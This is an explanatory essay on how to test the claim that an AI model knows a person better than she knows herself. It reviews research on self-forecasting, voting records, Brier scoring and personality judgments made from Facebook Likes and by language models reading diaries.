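# Testing the claim that an AI model knows a person better than they know themselves

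## What the claim says and what a test of it must contain

The claim that an AI model knows a person better than that person does belongs to an old dispute about self-knowledge, or how well people can report their feelings, explain their behavior and predict their choices. The claim took its present form in the mid-2010s, when writers applied it to the recommendation algorithms of companies such as Amazon and Facebook. People now make it about chatbots, which hold long conversations with users and, in many products, store details from one conversation for use in the next.

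The best-known version of the claim comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017), in *Homo Deus*, a talk on his book of the same name. He described a worldview he calls dataism, whose adherents let data guide their lives instead of their own feelings. Its central idea is that with enough computing power and enough data, especially from sensors on the body, Google or Facebook could build an algorithm that "knows you better than you know yourself". Harari gave the example of Amazon's Kindle, which already records which pages a reader takes slowly and where she gives up. He said that if it also had a camera with face recognition and sensors for blood pressure and brain activity, then by the end of *War and Peace* Amazon would have her personality type and a record of what moves her. It could then advise her on what to study, whom to date and whom to vote for.

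Harari closed the talk by calling all this a set of possibilities, not a forecast. The book is also guarded. Torenberg's *Dataism* quotes a passage in which Harari argues that organisms are algorithms with no single inner self and that their decisions come from genes, environment and chance. He concludes that an outside algorithm could, in theory, come to know a person far better than that person ever will. The argument has a gap even as a claim about what is possible in principle. If a person's choices have causes, somebody might measure them, but it doesn't follow that an outsider would know those causes better than the person, who has lived with many of them for decades.

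By 2026 the claim had also appeared in a first-person account. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Grant Blashki (2026), a clinician and associate professor at the University of Melbourne, describes ChatGPT's summary of his year. The summary covered 909 conversations and picked out three themes: his work on AI tools for general practice, his teaching and writing on planetary health, and his creative activities with his family. It came with a pixel-art picture of objects including a stethoscope and a mug of peppermint tea. He found it "accurate. Uncomfortably so", and it bothered him that he had accepted it at once, as though somebody had weighed the matter and reached a verdict.

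Milder versions of the claim are common. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI for personal or social purposes. The center describes the sample as representative and estimates that such users make up 27% of adult internet users. In the survey, 39% agreed that AI "understands me better than most people", which compares the chatbot with other people, not with the respondents themselves. And 35% said that their bot at times agrees with them too much, which may be part of why it seems so understanding.

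### Four claims under one phrase

"Knows you better" can refer to at least four different abilities, and Harari switches between them without saying so. To keep them apart, suppose an accountant is deciding whether to leave her firm. She has talked to a chatbot about work most evenings for half a year, and the chatbot stores those conversations. Someone who thinks the chatbot knows her better than she knows herself could mean any of the following.

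The claim could mean that the model predicts a person's behavior better than she does. For example, an employee expects to stay at her job at least until the summer, while the model forecasts that she will hand in her notice by Christmas. Harari has this ability in mind when he tells Nautilus, in *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, that an external system "can predict your choices and decisions". This version of the claim is the easiest to check, since the firm's payroll will show in January which forecast was right.

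They could mean description, an account of her traits and present state. The chatbot describes her as exhausted and avoiding conflict, while she says she is fine. Blashki's portrait is also a description in this sense. A payroll record can't settle who is right here, so researchers rely on questionnaires, ratings by people who know her, or a clinician's diagnosis, and these may well disagree. In the same Nautilus interview, Harari imagines a person who denies being angry while a monitoring system rates the anger at 6.8 out of 10. He sides with the system because he considers emotions biochemical processes that can be diagnosed the way flu can. But a doctor can check a flu diagnosis against a test for the virus. To build a scale of anger from heart rate and blood pressure, someone must first find out which people are angry, usually by asking them.

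The claim may instead be about her reasons. She thinks she wants to leave because of the pay, but the model's explanation is the new manager. In an interview with Noema, Harari describes algorithms that know what people feel "and why you feel that way". Her resignation would fit both explanations equally well, so a correct forecast of it is no evidence for either. To test them, one of the possible causes has to change. For example, the firm could raise her pay and keep the manager, and she would then stay or go. Even that is one case in which many other things could affect her decision, so the better evidence on reasons comes from experiments with many people.

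On the last reading, endorsement, the model knows which choice the accountant will be glad of. The criterion is her later verdict on the choice she made. Harari relies on this reading when he says that algorithms will make better decisions on people's behalf, and he supports it by pointing to people who look back after ten years on a course of study or a marriage and call it a stupid decision. He adds that the algorithm need only do better than the average human. That standard is lower than it sounds, and meeting it doesn't require knowing the person well. A careers adviser with good statistics might choose better than most clients do and still know very little about any of them. Another problem is that the accountant will live through only one of her two futures and can compare it with the other only in imagination.

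A model can succeed on one reading of the claim and fail on the others. It might correctly forecast her resignation because most people who ask about notice periods at midnight resign, even if nothing in its data bears on why she in particular wants to go. It might be right that she is exhausted but wrong that she will leave, because she has a mortgage. She and the model can also each be right on a different reading. Suppose the model predicts that she will leave and advises her to, but she says she will stay and does, and three years later she wishes she had gone. She predicted her own behavior better, but the model gave the advice she later endorsed. Which of them "knows her better" therefore depends on which ability is meant.

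### Why accuracy is not enough

The claim is a comparison, so a test of it must measure how well people predict themselves as well as how well the model predicts them. A high hit rate for the model is not enough, although many people treat it as support for the claim. Suppose a model predicts which of a hundred accountants will still be at their firm in a year and gets 90 right. If the accountants predict their own cases and get 96 right, they know themselves better than the model does on this question. On a harder question, such as which of two job offers they will accept, the model might get 60 right and the people themselves 52. Then the model's mediocre score would support the claim.

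A study of Facebook users that Harari cites in the book shows how easily a test can leave this out. *A Brief History of Tomorrow* (2017), a minister's discussion of the book on Patheos, includes his account of the study. More than 86,000 volunteers filled in a hundred-item personality questionnaire, and an algorithm predicted their answers from the pages and pictures they had Liked on Facebook. With 300 Likes, it predicted the answers better than the volunteers' spouses did. This does test the algorithm against the spouses, but because the volunteers' own answers were the standard of accuracy, the algorithm could at best match the volunteers. In a passage reproduced in Eliason's *Homo Deus*, a page of highlights from the book, Harari also reports that the algorithm judged participants' substance use and the size of their social networks more accurately than the participants did. That claim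 has the right form because it compares the person with the algorithm on something other than the questionnaire. However, the questionnaire results provide no evidence for it, and testing it requires a separate design.

### The parts of a fair test

Any such design starts with a criterion, which is the later fact or report against which the researcher scores a forecast. The researcher should set it before anyone makes a forecast, and it should not have a built-in bias toward either side, as the questionnaire did. For the accountant's resignation, the criterion can be whether she is on the payroll on a named date. The researcher can use "whether she is better off" only after somebody has decided who will judge that and when.

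The model's prediction should be compared with the person's self-forecast, her own prediction of what she will do, feel or choose. Both should answer the same question, for the same date and in the same form, so if the model gives a probability, she should too. Blashki made no self-forecast. He read a finished summary and recognised himself in it, which is much easier than naming the themes of his year without seeing a summary first. If he had first written down three themes of his own, and someone had then checked both lists against his diary, the test would have compared his knowledge of himself with the model's, and he might have done better.

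A test must also have information parity, meaning that the person and the model forecast from comparable information at the same time. Much of the popular case for the claim fails this condition. In the newspaper essay *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, Harari (2016) wrote that medical decisions increasingly rest on the calculations of computers "who know you better than you know yourself", and gave Angelina Jolie as his example. In 2013 Jolie took a genetic test, which showed that she was carrying a dangerous mutation. The computer's only advantage was a laboratory result that she had not yet seen. Once she read it, she had the same information as the computer, along with much else about her life that was relevant to her decision.

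Parity can also fail because the person has information that the model lacks. The accountant may know that her husband has a job offer in another city, and may never have mentioned it to the chatbot. If she then correctly predicts that she will resign and the model doesn't, she has done better because she knew about the offer, and we learn little about how well either of them interprets evidence.

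A researcher can bring the accountant's information and the model's closer to parity. Before asking for the self-forecast, she can show the accountant the stored conversations and anything else the model has, such as a calendar or sleep records from a watch. She can also remove from the model any record that the accountant can't see. She should collect both forecasts on the same day, because whoever goes later may know about events that the other didn't, and a job interview in the diary is a large hint. Perfect parity is impossible, since nobody can hand over a lifetime of memory. These steps also don't change the fact that the model was trained on the writing of a great many other people, which the accountant has not read. That writing gives the model information about people in general, so it is better to account for it separately, through the base rate.

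*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models, shows the value of changing one thing at a time. It held the information fixed and varied only the subject of the question, asking a model to answer either for itself or for capable AI agents in general. The general answers predicted a model's behaviour no worse than its answers about itself. The average of other models' forecasts about themselves even fitted a given model's behaviour better than that model's own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24). These results don't carry over to people, who may have access to themselves that these models lack. But if the study had changed the information and the subject together, the researchers could not have told which made the difference, and a comparison between a person and a model runs the same risk.

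Harari's algorithm is supposed to win because it has data the person lacks, so one could object, with some force, that parity removes its reason for winning. A test without parity is still worth running, because it shows whether the model with its records can outdo the person as she normally is, and for a patient or an employer that may be the practical question. But it can't show why the model wins. If the accountant catches up once she reads her own sleep records, the remedy for her poor self-forecast is to give her the records. If she reads them and still does worse than the model, then the model draws more from the same evidence about her than she does, which is much closer to what people mean by knowing someone.

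A model's score should be judged against a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is below 100% even for a perfect forecaster, because people sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a preprint on AI copies of personalities, similarly argues that the best possible clone would diverge from the original as the original would have diverged from itself. The floor is the base rate, which is how common an answer or behaviour is in a population. Anyone can use it as a forecast without knowing the individual. If nine in ten accountants stay in their jobs in any given year, predicting that a particular accountant will stay is right nine times in ten, and a model has to beat that rate before its forecast counts as knowledge of her.

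Finally, the test must keep the model from influencing the outcome it forecasts. If the chatbot tells the accountant every evening that she is ready to leave, and she leaves, the forecast came true partly because she heard it. Blashki similarly worries that a coherent portrait of a person "begins to define" that person. Influence can also make a good forecast fail, as when she hears that she is about to resign and stays out of stubbornness. The simplest safeguard is to use a model she has never talked to and seal its forecast until the payroll for the agreed date is in.

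## Contests between people's forecasts of their own behaviour and other forecasts

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists and political scientists asked people what they were going to do, got a second forecast from another person or from a record of past behaviour, and checked both against what happened. These studies are still relevant because they measure how well people forecast their own behaviour.

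### Good deeds and the Brier score

Some of the simplest contests concern things that people feel they ought to do. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reviews two decades of such work from Dunning's psychology laboratory at Cornell University. In one study, by Dunning and Nicholas Epley, 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming American Cancer Society sale, and they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one. Only 43% did. In a laboratory game where two players can cooperate or betray each other, 84% said they would cooperate, and participants expected 64% of the others to. In fact, 61% did. Before a presidential election, 90% of the eligible students in a psychology class said they would vote. Other students, who had read a few facts about each of them, such as their interest in the election, forecast that 67% would. The actual turnout was 61%.

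The forecasts about other people came closer each time, but these figures describe groups. Someone could guess the daffodil rate exactly and have no idea which students would buy. Dunning therefore also reports correlations, which show how well a forecaster separates the people who act from those who don't (0 means no relation between forecast and outcome, 1 a perfect match). In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of their own turnout correlated .51 with what they did. Forecasts by peers who had five pieces of information about each voter correlated .48. The peers did almost as well with very little information, but that information came from the voters themselves, so the peers were partly repeating what the voters had told them about their own interest.

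A correlation has a weakness of its own. If every student overstated her chance of voting by 20 points, the correlation would stay exactly the same. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, penalises both kinds of error. Each forecaster gives a probability *p* that something will happen. The outcome *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average squared difference between them:

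Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose that in June four accountants each forecast the chance that they will still be at their firm at Christmas, and a model also forecasts that chance for each of them.

| Accountant | Her forecast of staying | Model's forecast | Outcome | Her squared error | Model's squared error |
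|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | stayed | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 90% | 70% | stayed | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| C | 100% | 60% | left | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| D | 30% | 60% | left | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Three of the four accountants forecast their own behaviour more accurately than the model did, but the model has the better overall score because C was certain and wrong. A forecaster who knew only that nine in ten accountants stay, and gave everyone a 90% chance of staying, would have scored 0.41, worse than both the model and the accountants. Giving everyone a 50% chance would have beaten the accountants. With only four people, one bad forecast can decide the result, so a real test needs hundreds.

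Squaring the errors also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a person believes her chance of staying is *q* and states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest (best) when *p* equals *q*. Someone who thinks 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 100%. A yes-or-no question does not penalise overstating confidence in this way.

The score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so it can also show where an advantage comes from. The students who forecast 90% turnout for themselves, when 61% voted, were 29 points too high on average, which adds 0.084 to their score. Their peers were 6 points too high, which adds less than 0.004. If students and peers sort voters from non-voters about equally well, much of the peers' advantage comes from being less optimistic. A researcher could remove that part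 of the advantage by lowering every self-forecast by the usual overestimate, without learning anything about any individual.

### Voting records against voters' intentions

Voting is well suited to these contests because many American states publish who voted, though not whom they voted for. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) matched 29,403 interviews from seven pre-election surveys to these records. Five of the surveys preceded the 2008 presidential election, one the 2009 election in New Jersey, and one the 2011 recall elections in Wisconsin, in which voters decided whether to remove state senators from office.

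Of those who said they would vote, 13% in 2008, 54% in New Jersey and 17% in Wisconsin did not. Pollsters already knew about that error but were less familiar with the opposite one. In 2008, only 201 people said they didn't expect to vote, but 55% of them did. The rate was 29% among more than 3,000 such people in New Jersey and 40% among 473 in Wisconsin.

Rogers and Aida's counts also allow a comparison with the base rate. Among people who gave a firm yes or no in 2008, self-forecasts were right 85.8% of the time, and a forecast that all of them would vote would have been right 86.0% of the time. In New Jersey, self-forecasts were right for 52% of people, and a forecast that nobody would vote would have been right for 59%. Self-forecasts were more accurate than the base rate only in Wisconsin, by 80% to 78%. The comparison gives the base rate an advantage because it uses the turnout, which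 nobody knows before the election. The New Jersey sample was also unusually hard to forecast, because the organisers had picked people who voted in 2008 and skipped 2006.

A better rival was available in advance, in each person's own record of voting. To compare it with the self-forecast, Rogers and Aida used a regression with both in it. In its simplest form this is an equation:

outcome = *a* + *b* × self-forecast + *c* × rival forecast

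The researcher estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from people whose outcome is known. If *c* is clearly different from zero while the self-forecast is in the equation, the rival forecast contains useful information that the person's answer lacked. In the same way, *b* shows whether the person's answer adds anything to the rival forecast. If both are clearly different from zero, neither forecast contains all the useful information, and a combination does better than either alone. With a yes-or-no outcome such as turnout, researchers usually pass the right-hand side through a logistic curve, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

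Rogers and Aida report how much of the variation in turnout each version of the equation explained, allowing for age and gender throughout:

| Election | Self-forecast only | Past voting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| 2009 New Jersey | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |

These percentages measure how much better an equation fits the data than one with no predictors, not how often a forecast was right. Past voting was a better predictor than the self-forecast in all three elections, by the widest margin in 2008. Rogers and Aida write that adding past voting to the self-forecast more than doubled the variation explained each time, but by their figures it did so only in 2008. The variation explained slightly less than doubled in New Jersey and rose by about 60% in Wisconsin.

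The self-forecast was less accurate, but it still added information beyond a person's voting history. In 2008, among people who had voted in both of the previous two general elections, 93% of those who said they were almost certain to vote did so, as did 76% of those who said they wouldn't. Among people who had voted in neither, the figures were 65% and 32%. People's forecasts were more accurate when they expected to repeat their past behaviour than when they expected to change it.

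Reminding people of their past voting did not improve their forecasts in part of the Wisconsin survey that comes close to a test of information parity. Interviewers asked a random half of the respondents whether they had voted in an election the previous April before asking about the coming one, and asked the other half in the reverse order. About 80% remembered correctly. Of the people who recalled first, 80.4% forecast their own turnout correctly, compared with 80.3% of the rest. These voters had much of the relevant evidence and either had already used it or gave it too little weight, but Rogers and Aida can't tell which. People also did not forecast better as the 2008 election came nearer, over five months of interviews.

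Two features of the design could bias the comparison. Asking people to predict whether they will vote may make them more likely to do so, which would inflate the accuracy of their forecasts, although the evidence for that effect is mixed, according to *Walking the walk?*, an article on experiments with young voters. Rogers and Aida also fitted the equations to elections that had already happened. A forecaster working in advance would have to use weights from an earlier election and would probably do somewhat worse.

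### What a stranger can hear on the telephone

Rogers, ten Brinke and Carney (2016), in *Unacquainted callers can predict which citizens will vote*, studied forecasters who had far less information. In the week before the same New Jersey election, callers for a campaign to raise turnout asked people whether they planned to vote. They read a 15-second encouragement to those who said yes, ended the call, and rated how likely the person was to vote on a five-step scale from 0 to 100%. The calls probably overlap with the New Jersey interviews that Rogers and Aida analysed, so the two results are not fully independent.

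Of the 4,463 people who said they would vote and received a rating, 47% voted. Those the callers rated 100% likely to vote were nearly twice as likely to do so as those rated 0%, 74% of whom did not vote. The ratings still predicted turnout after the researchers controlled for race, age, gender and previous voting. The callers had therefore noticed something that was in neither people's answers nor their records.

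The advantage was small, though. The equation with the callers' ratings classified 58.5% of these people correctly, against 53% for a forecast that nobody would vote. A second study covered 3,064 Texans before the 2010 election for governor. There, 38% of those who said yes voted, and the equation classified 64.2% of them correctly, against 62% for a forecast that nobody would vote. Callers had some idea which promises to doubt, but when callers in the second study also rated people who said no or were unsure, Rogers and colleagues found no reliable relation between these ratings and turnout.

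An analysis of recordings of the Texan calls found that people who sounded uncertain or insecure, or who took longer to answer, were less likely to vote, and callers accordingly rated their chances of voting lower. Callers also gave lower ratings to people who sounded tense or nervous, although this had no relation to turnout. They overlooked filler words such as "um", even though these were linked to turnout.

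A voter who hesitates before saying yes probably has some doubt. The interviewers asked her a plain question and recorded yes, no or unsure, while the callers had a five-step scale. Yes is also the respectable answer. If the researchers had asked voters for a probability and rewarded accuracy, some of the callers' advantage might have disappeared. The two studies are good evidence that a stranger can add to what people state about their future behaviour, but it is less clear whether a stranger can add to what they privately expect.

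Other researchers have used implicit measures, tests that infer an attitude indirectly, often from how quickly a person pairs words or pictures. They hoped to detect leanings that undecided voters can't report. *Do Implicit Attitudes Predict Actual Voting Behavior Particularly for Undecided Voters?* describes a test of this idea in real elections. Stated attitudes predicted votes better than the implicit measures did for both decided and undecided voters, and the implicit measures worked worse for undecided voters than for decided ones. This result is evidence against the assumption that an indirect signal must be more accurate than what a person says.

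### Why people discount their own record

Dunning attributes the poor self-forecasts to people understanding others fairly well but treating themselves as exceptions. In experiments he ran with Erik Helzer in 2012, students forecast their next exam mark, and a stranger who knew only the student's previous mark forecast it at least as accurately. The students gave too much weight to the mark they were aiming for when forecasting their own results, but relied on past marks, which were a better guide, when forecasting someone else's.

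People also expect circumstances to affect others more than themselves. Emily Balcetis and Dunning described a scene to students in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. The students thought they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected other people's helping to fall from 72% alone to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the spill, actual helping fell from 50% to 23%. The students overestimated how often everyone would help, but they predicted the size of the drop roughly correctly for others and expected no drop for themselves.

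The pattern may not be universal. In another study Dunning describes, children at a summer school on Mallorca forecast how many sweets they would give to other children. A week later, the researchers asked them to give. Children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had forecast, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave as many as they had predicted.

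If people make an exception of themselves, they should also think they are harder to predict than others. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler reported this belief in 2010, with a very large effect. In *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment three times with 1,031 participants in all. Participants rated how predictable events such as their choice of university, career and spouse had been or would be, either for themselves or for someone close to them. They rated their own lives as less predictable, but the pooled difference was 0.36 standard deviations, about a third of the original 1.08. The effect was clearer for future events than for past ones.

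The belief disappeared when the same person rated both lives. In that version, the 434 participants gave themselves and the other person the same average rating, 3.44 on a seven-point scale. But first forecasting somebody similar may not help people forecast themselves better. Students in the daffodil study made both forecasts and still put themselves 27 points above their peers. Perhaps comparison corrects a neutral judgment about predictability more easily than a flattering one about generosity. The predictability ratings show only what people believe, because the experiments did not test whether either life was in fact harder to predict.

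### Friends and recorders

Most of the behaviours in the studies described so far were single acts with some moral or civic weight. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl compared people's predictions of their own everyday behaviour with other people's predictions. They first asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can judge the frequency of 25 everyday behaviours, in themselves and in others they know well. For every behaviour except laughing, the residents thought people would be clearly more accurate about themselves.

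Eighty students then rated how much they did such things compared with the average person, and each named three people who knew them well, mostly friends and parents, to rate them too. For four days the students carried a small recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes without their knowing when. Research assistants listened to the recordings, an average of 300 per student, and coded what the student was doing. The researchers could then count 20 behaviours without asking anyone's opinion.

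Averaged over the 20 behaviours, the students' own ratings correlated .26 with the recordings, as did the combined ratings of people who knew them. A single friend's ratings correlated .23. Students more accurately rated how much they argued (.28 against −.05), while others more accurately rated how much the students talked to people one-on-one (.25 against −.06) and how often they attended class (.33 against .07). Only these three differences were statistically significant, and with about 80 students and 20 behaviours, some of them may be due to chance.

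Vazire and Mehl put students' ratings of their own behaviour and ratings by their friends and family into one regression. Adding the friends' and family's ratings to the students' own improved predictions for seven of the 20 behaviours. Adding the students' ratings to those of friends and family also improved predictions for seven, some of them the same. The average gain was the same in both directions, so neither source was better overall, and the two combined were better than either alone.

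The conditions were not quite equal. The students rated themselves before the recording began, but the researchers wrote to the friends and relatives only after the students had finished, so some friends and relatives may have seen or heard about the days being scored. The students had advantages too, since many of the friends and relatives lived elsewhere and the students could steer their own behaviour towards their ratings. The method also covers only what a microphone can pick up, so it missed, for instance, whether someone was being helpful or competitive.

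### How the criterion decides the winner

Vazire and Mehl wanted recordings because earlier contests had given contradictory results, depending on the criterion. When researchers scored both sides against behaviour they observed in a laboratory, other people did at least as well as the self and often better. In one such study, ratings by people who knew the participants had an average correlation of .44 with the coded behaviour, compared with .28 for the participants' own ratings. In another, the predictions of strangers who had met the participants only briefly correlated .65 with the participants' outgoing behaviour, compared with .39 for the participants' own predictions. In a third, participants' judgments of their peers' performance in a group task correlated .84 with the criterion, compared with .58 for their judgments of their own performance. The criterion in that study was the judgment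 of psychologists who were watching, however, and observers may tend to agree with one another.

People forecast their own behaviour better than others did when the forecasts were checked against the people's own reports. In one study, people and those close to them forecast events in the people's lives over the next six months, such as playing cards, forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. The researchers then asked the people what had happened, and their own forecasts matched these reports better. Part of that advantage must be real, since people know their own plans. But a person who wrongly thinks she is forgetful will both forecast forgotten appointments and remember forgetting them, so her mistake counts as accuracy. Vazire and Mehl conclude that such studies can't show who forecasts better.

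Using outcomes that neither side reports avoids the problem but creates others. Vazire and Mehl cite work on military recruits in which ratings by others often improved on self-ratings in predicting early discharge. But discharge also depends on officers, injuries and many other things besides the recruit's character. Vazire and Mehl used recordings to try to get a criterion that was independent of both sides and typical of daily life, and on that criterion neither side predicted better.

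In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire later argued that people know their inner traits, such as anxiety and optimism, better than others do, whereas others who know them well are better judges of their outward behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. The second claim fits only some of the recordings, since students judged how much they argued better than their friends did. The first claim is difficult to test because anxiety, like the anger in Harari's example, has no obvious measure apart from what the person says about it. People may really know their inner traits better, but with the usual study designs, researchers can't distinguish a real advantage from one guaranteed by the choice of criterion.

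Any researcher who puts an AI model into such a contest will face the same difficulty. Scoring the forecasts against the user's own questionnaire answers favours the user, as it did in the Facebook study, and scoring them against the kind of digital record the model uses, such as messages sent or hours online, favours the model.

Published studies that score a person's and a language model's forecasts of the same later behaviour are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. The voting studies suggest that a model with a voter's turnout history could probably beat her own forecast fairly easily. But so could Rogers and Aida's equation, which uses only her age, gender and past turnout, so such a win would be little evidence that the model understands her. A more demanding test would put three forecasts into one regression: the person's stated probability, a simple formula based on her record,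 and the model's probability. The model would have to improve on the other two combined in predicting behaviour that came after all three forecasts.

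## Judging personality from data and checking it against self-description

Studies that check a computer's description of a person are easier to find than studies that check its forecasts. They usually concern personality, meaning a person's typical patterns of behaviour, thought and feeling, and most check the description against a questionnaire the person fills in about herself. Many use the "Big Five" traits, which are openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood).

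### Facebook Likes against friends and family

The best known of these is the study of Facebook users that Harari cites, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). It used an app called myPersonality to collect 100-item questionnaires and Likes from 86,220 volunteers.

The model was a form of linear regression. For each trait, the computer estimated a weight for every Like, and a person's predicted score was the sum of the weights of the things she had Liked:

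predicted trait = *a* + *b*₁ × Like₁ + *b*₂ × Like₂ + …

Each Like counts as 1 if the volunteer clicked it and 0 if not. With so many possible Likes, an ordinary regression would fit chance patterns in the sample, so Youyou and colleagues used LASSO regression, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They split the volunteers into ten groups, estimated the weights on nine and predicted the scores of the tenth, then repeated this for each group. The prediction for each person therefore never used that person's own questionnaire answers.

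*Facebook's Infection*, an account of the study from the University of Cambridge, where two of the researchers worked, lists some of the associations between Likes and personality. People who Liked Salvador Dalí or meditation tended to score high on openness. Those who Liked Minecraft or Wikipedia tended to be shy and reserved, and those who Liked Ferrari tended to be calm. These are correlations across thousands of people, and they don't explain why any one person is shy.

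For the human comparison, volunteers could invite friends and relatives to rate them on a 10-item questionnaire. Of the volunteers, 17,622 had one rater and 14,410 had two. Averaged over the five traits, the friends' ratings correlated .49 with the volunteers' own ratings, and the model's judgments correlated .56. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model's judgments would correctly identify which of two random volunteers rates herself higher on a trait 69% of the time. Using the friends' ratings would give the right answer 66% of the time, and guessing would give it 50% of the time.

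The model was more accurate when it had more Likes. It needed 10 to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the model to do better than a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

The model and the friends both tried to predict the volunteer's self-rating, but they differed in most other ways. Friends relied on what they knew of the person, while the model had only her Likes. Friends answered ten questions, about two per trait, and such a short scale measures a trait roughly, which lowers the correlation unless researchers correct for it. The biggest difference is that the model had learned from tens of thousands of completed questionnaires how people with certain Likes describe themselves, while no one had ever told the friends how close their guesses were. Still, the researchers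 found that the friends' accuracy was similar to the average in decades of earlier studies.

Two computer judgments of the same person also matched each other more closely than two friends' judgments did. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a colleague and a sister see a person in different places and can disagree when each is right about a different part of her life.

### Language models reading people's own words

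Researchers had to train the 2015 model on thousands of questionnaires before it could judge anyone. With a language model, they can instead supply some text and ask for a rating directly, which they call zero-shot scoring. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated people's personalities from their Facebook status updates, and these ratings had a modest average correlation of .29 with the users' own. Newer models did little better with similar material. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on two years of Facebook posts. The best correlations, which came from averaging over both models and both years, ranged from .18 for neuroticism to .31 for openness, even after a correction for measurement error in the questionnaire.

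Ratings from diaries and recorded thoughts have agreed better with self-ratings. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial language models material from people who had recorded whatever was on their minds and from others who had kept short daily video diaries. The models' Big Five ratings agreed with the self-ratings about as well as established benchmarks or better, and the average over all the models agreed best.

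The University of Michigan's press release on the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, appears to contradict itself about those benchmarks. It first says that the models' scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did, but later warns that the study "did not test how well AI compares with judgments from friends or family". The paper's abstract explains this by listing self–other agreement, the usual match between a person's self-rating and a friend's, among the "established benchmarks". Wright and colleagues took the level of agreement from other research and did not collect ratings from participants' friends.

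Such a comparison is much weaker than one made within a single study, because the groups differ in their members, the questionnaires they use and how well the raters know them. Averaging the ratings of seven models also removes some of their individual errors. Averaging several friends' ratings would do the same, so it would be fair to compare the averaged models with a panel of friends.

The sample was also small, a little over 160 people. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the diary group, describes the procedure and its precision in more detail. Each day for about two weeks, 108 people talked for about a minute about the day's most significant event, including what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. That gave the models around 1,800 words per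 person. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each entry from 0 to 100 on five kinds of psychological difficulty, such as negative emotion, detachment from others and impulsiveness. At the end of each day, the participants rated themselves on an 81-item questionnaire covering the same five areas.

The models' scores correlated .42 on average with the participants' own, ranging from .32 in the weakest area to .61 for negative emotion. With 108 people, the 95% range around a single correlation of .42 is about .25 to .56, which is too wide to tell whether the models would do better or worse than a friend. The models were less accurate at tracking changes in one person from day to day, where the average correlation was .28.

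It is also unclear whether general-purpose models are the best tool. Wright and colleagues report that theirs matched or outperformed models built specifically to judge personality. However, in a large sample of open-ended answers, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that zero-shot scoring agreed least with the self-ratings, and that agreement rose as the researchers tailored the models more closely to the task.

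### Why the person can't lose

A model can at best match a person's self-knowledge in any test scored against her own description, which includes all the agreement figures so far. Suppose the accountant rates herself as easy-going and her model rates her as quarrelsome. The researcher will count this as an error by the model, even if everyone in her office would agree with the model's rating.

It doesn't follow that the model knows her less well, only that agreement can't settle the matter. Suppose that her self-rating equals her real trait plus an error of her own, such as modesty or a misread question, and that this error is unrelated to both the trait and the model's judgment. Then, across many people:

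*r*(model, trait) = *r*(model, self-rating) ÷ *r*(self-rating, trait)

The model's judgments correlated .56 with self-ratings in the Facebook study. If self-ratings correlate .9 with the real trait, the model correlates .62 with it, and self-ratings are much more accurate. If self-ratings correlate only .7 with the trait, the model correlates .80 and is more accurate. The two are equally accurate when self-ratings correlate about .75. A model can become more accurate than the self-ratings it learned from because individual errors tend to cancel out over thousands of people. But the .56 fits either result, so researchers need another measure of the trait to find out which is true.

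The assumption about errors may also be false. If people who exaggerate how organised they are tend to Like pages about productivity, the model learns the exaggeration along with the trait. The problem is probably worse when a language model reads a diary, because the same person writes the diary and answers the questionnaire. If the accountant plays down her quarrels in both, the model's ratings will match hers and its measured accuracy will rise. Ringwald and colleagues even told their models to "respond as if you are the participant", which instructs them to reproduce the participant's self-description, including any errors.

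### Predicting something other than the questionnaire

Psychologists get around this limit by testing external validity, which is how well a judgment of a person predicts outcomes other than her self-description. They take the five trait scores from the person, her friends and the model, and compare how well each set predicts a fact such as her field of study.

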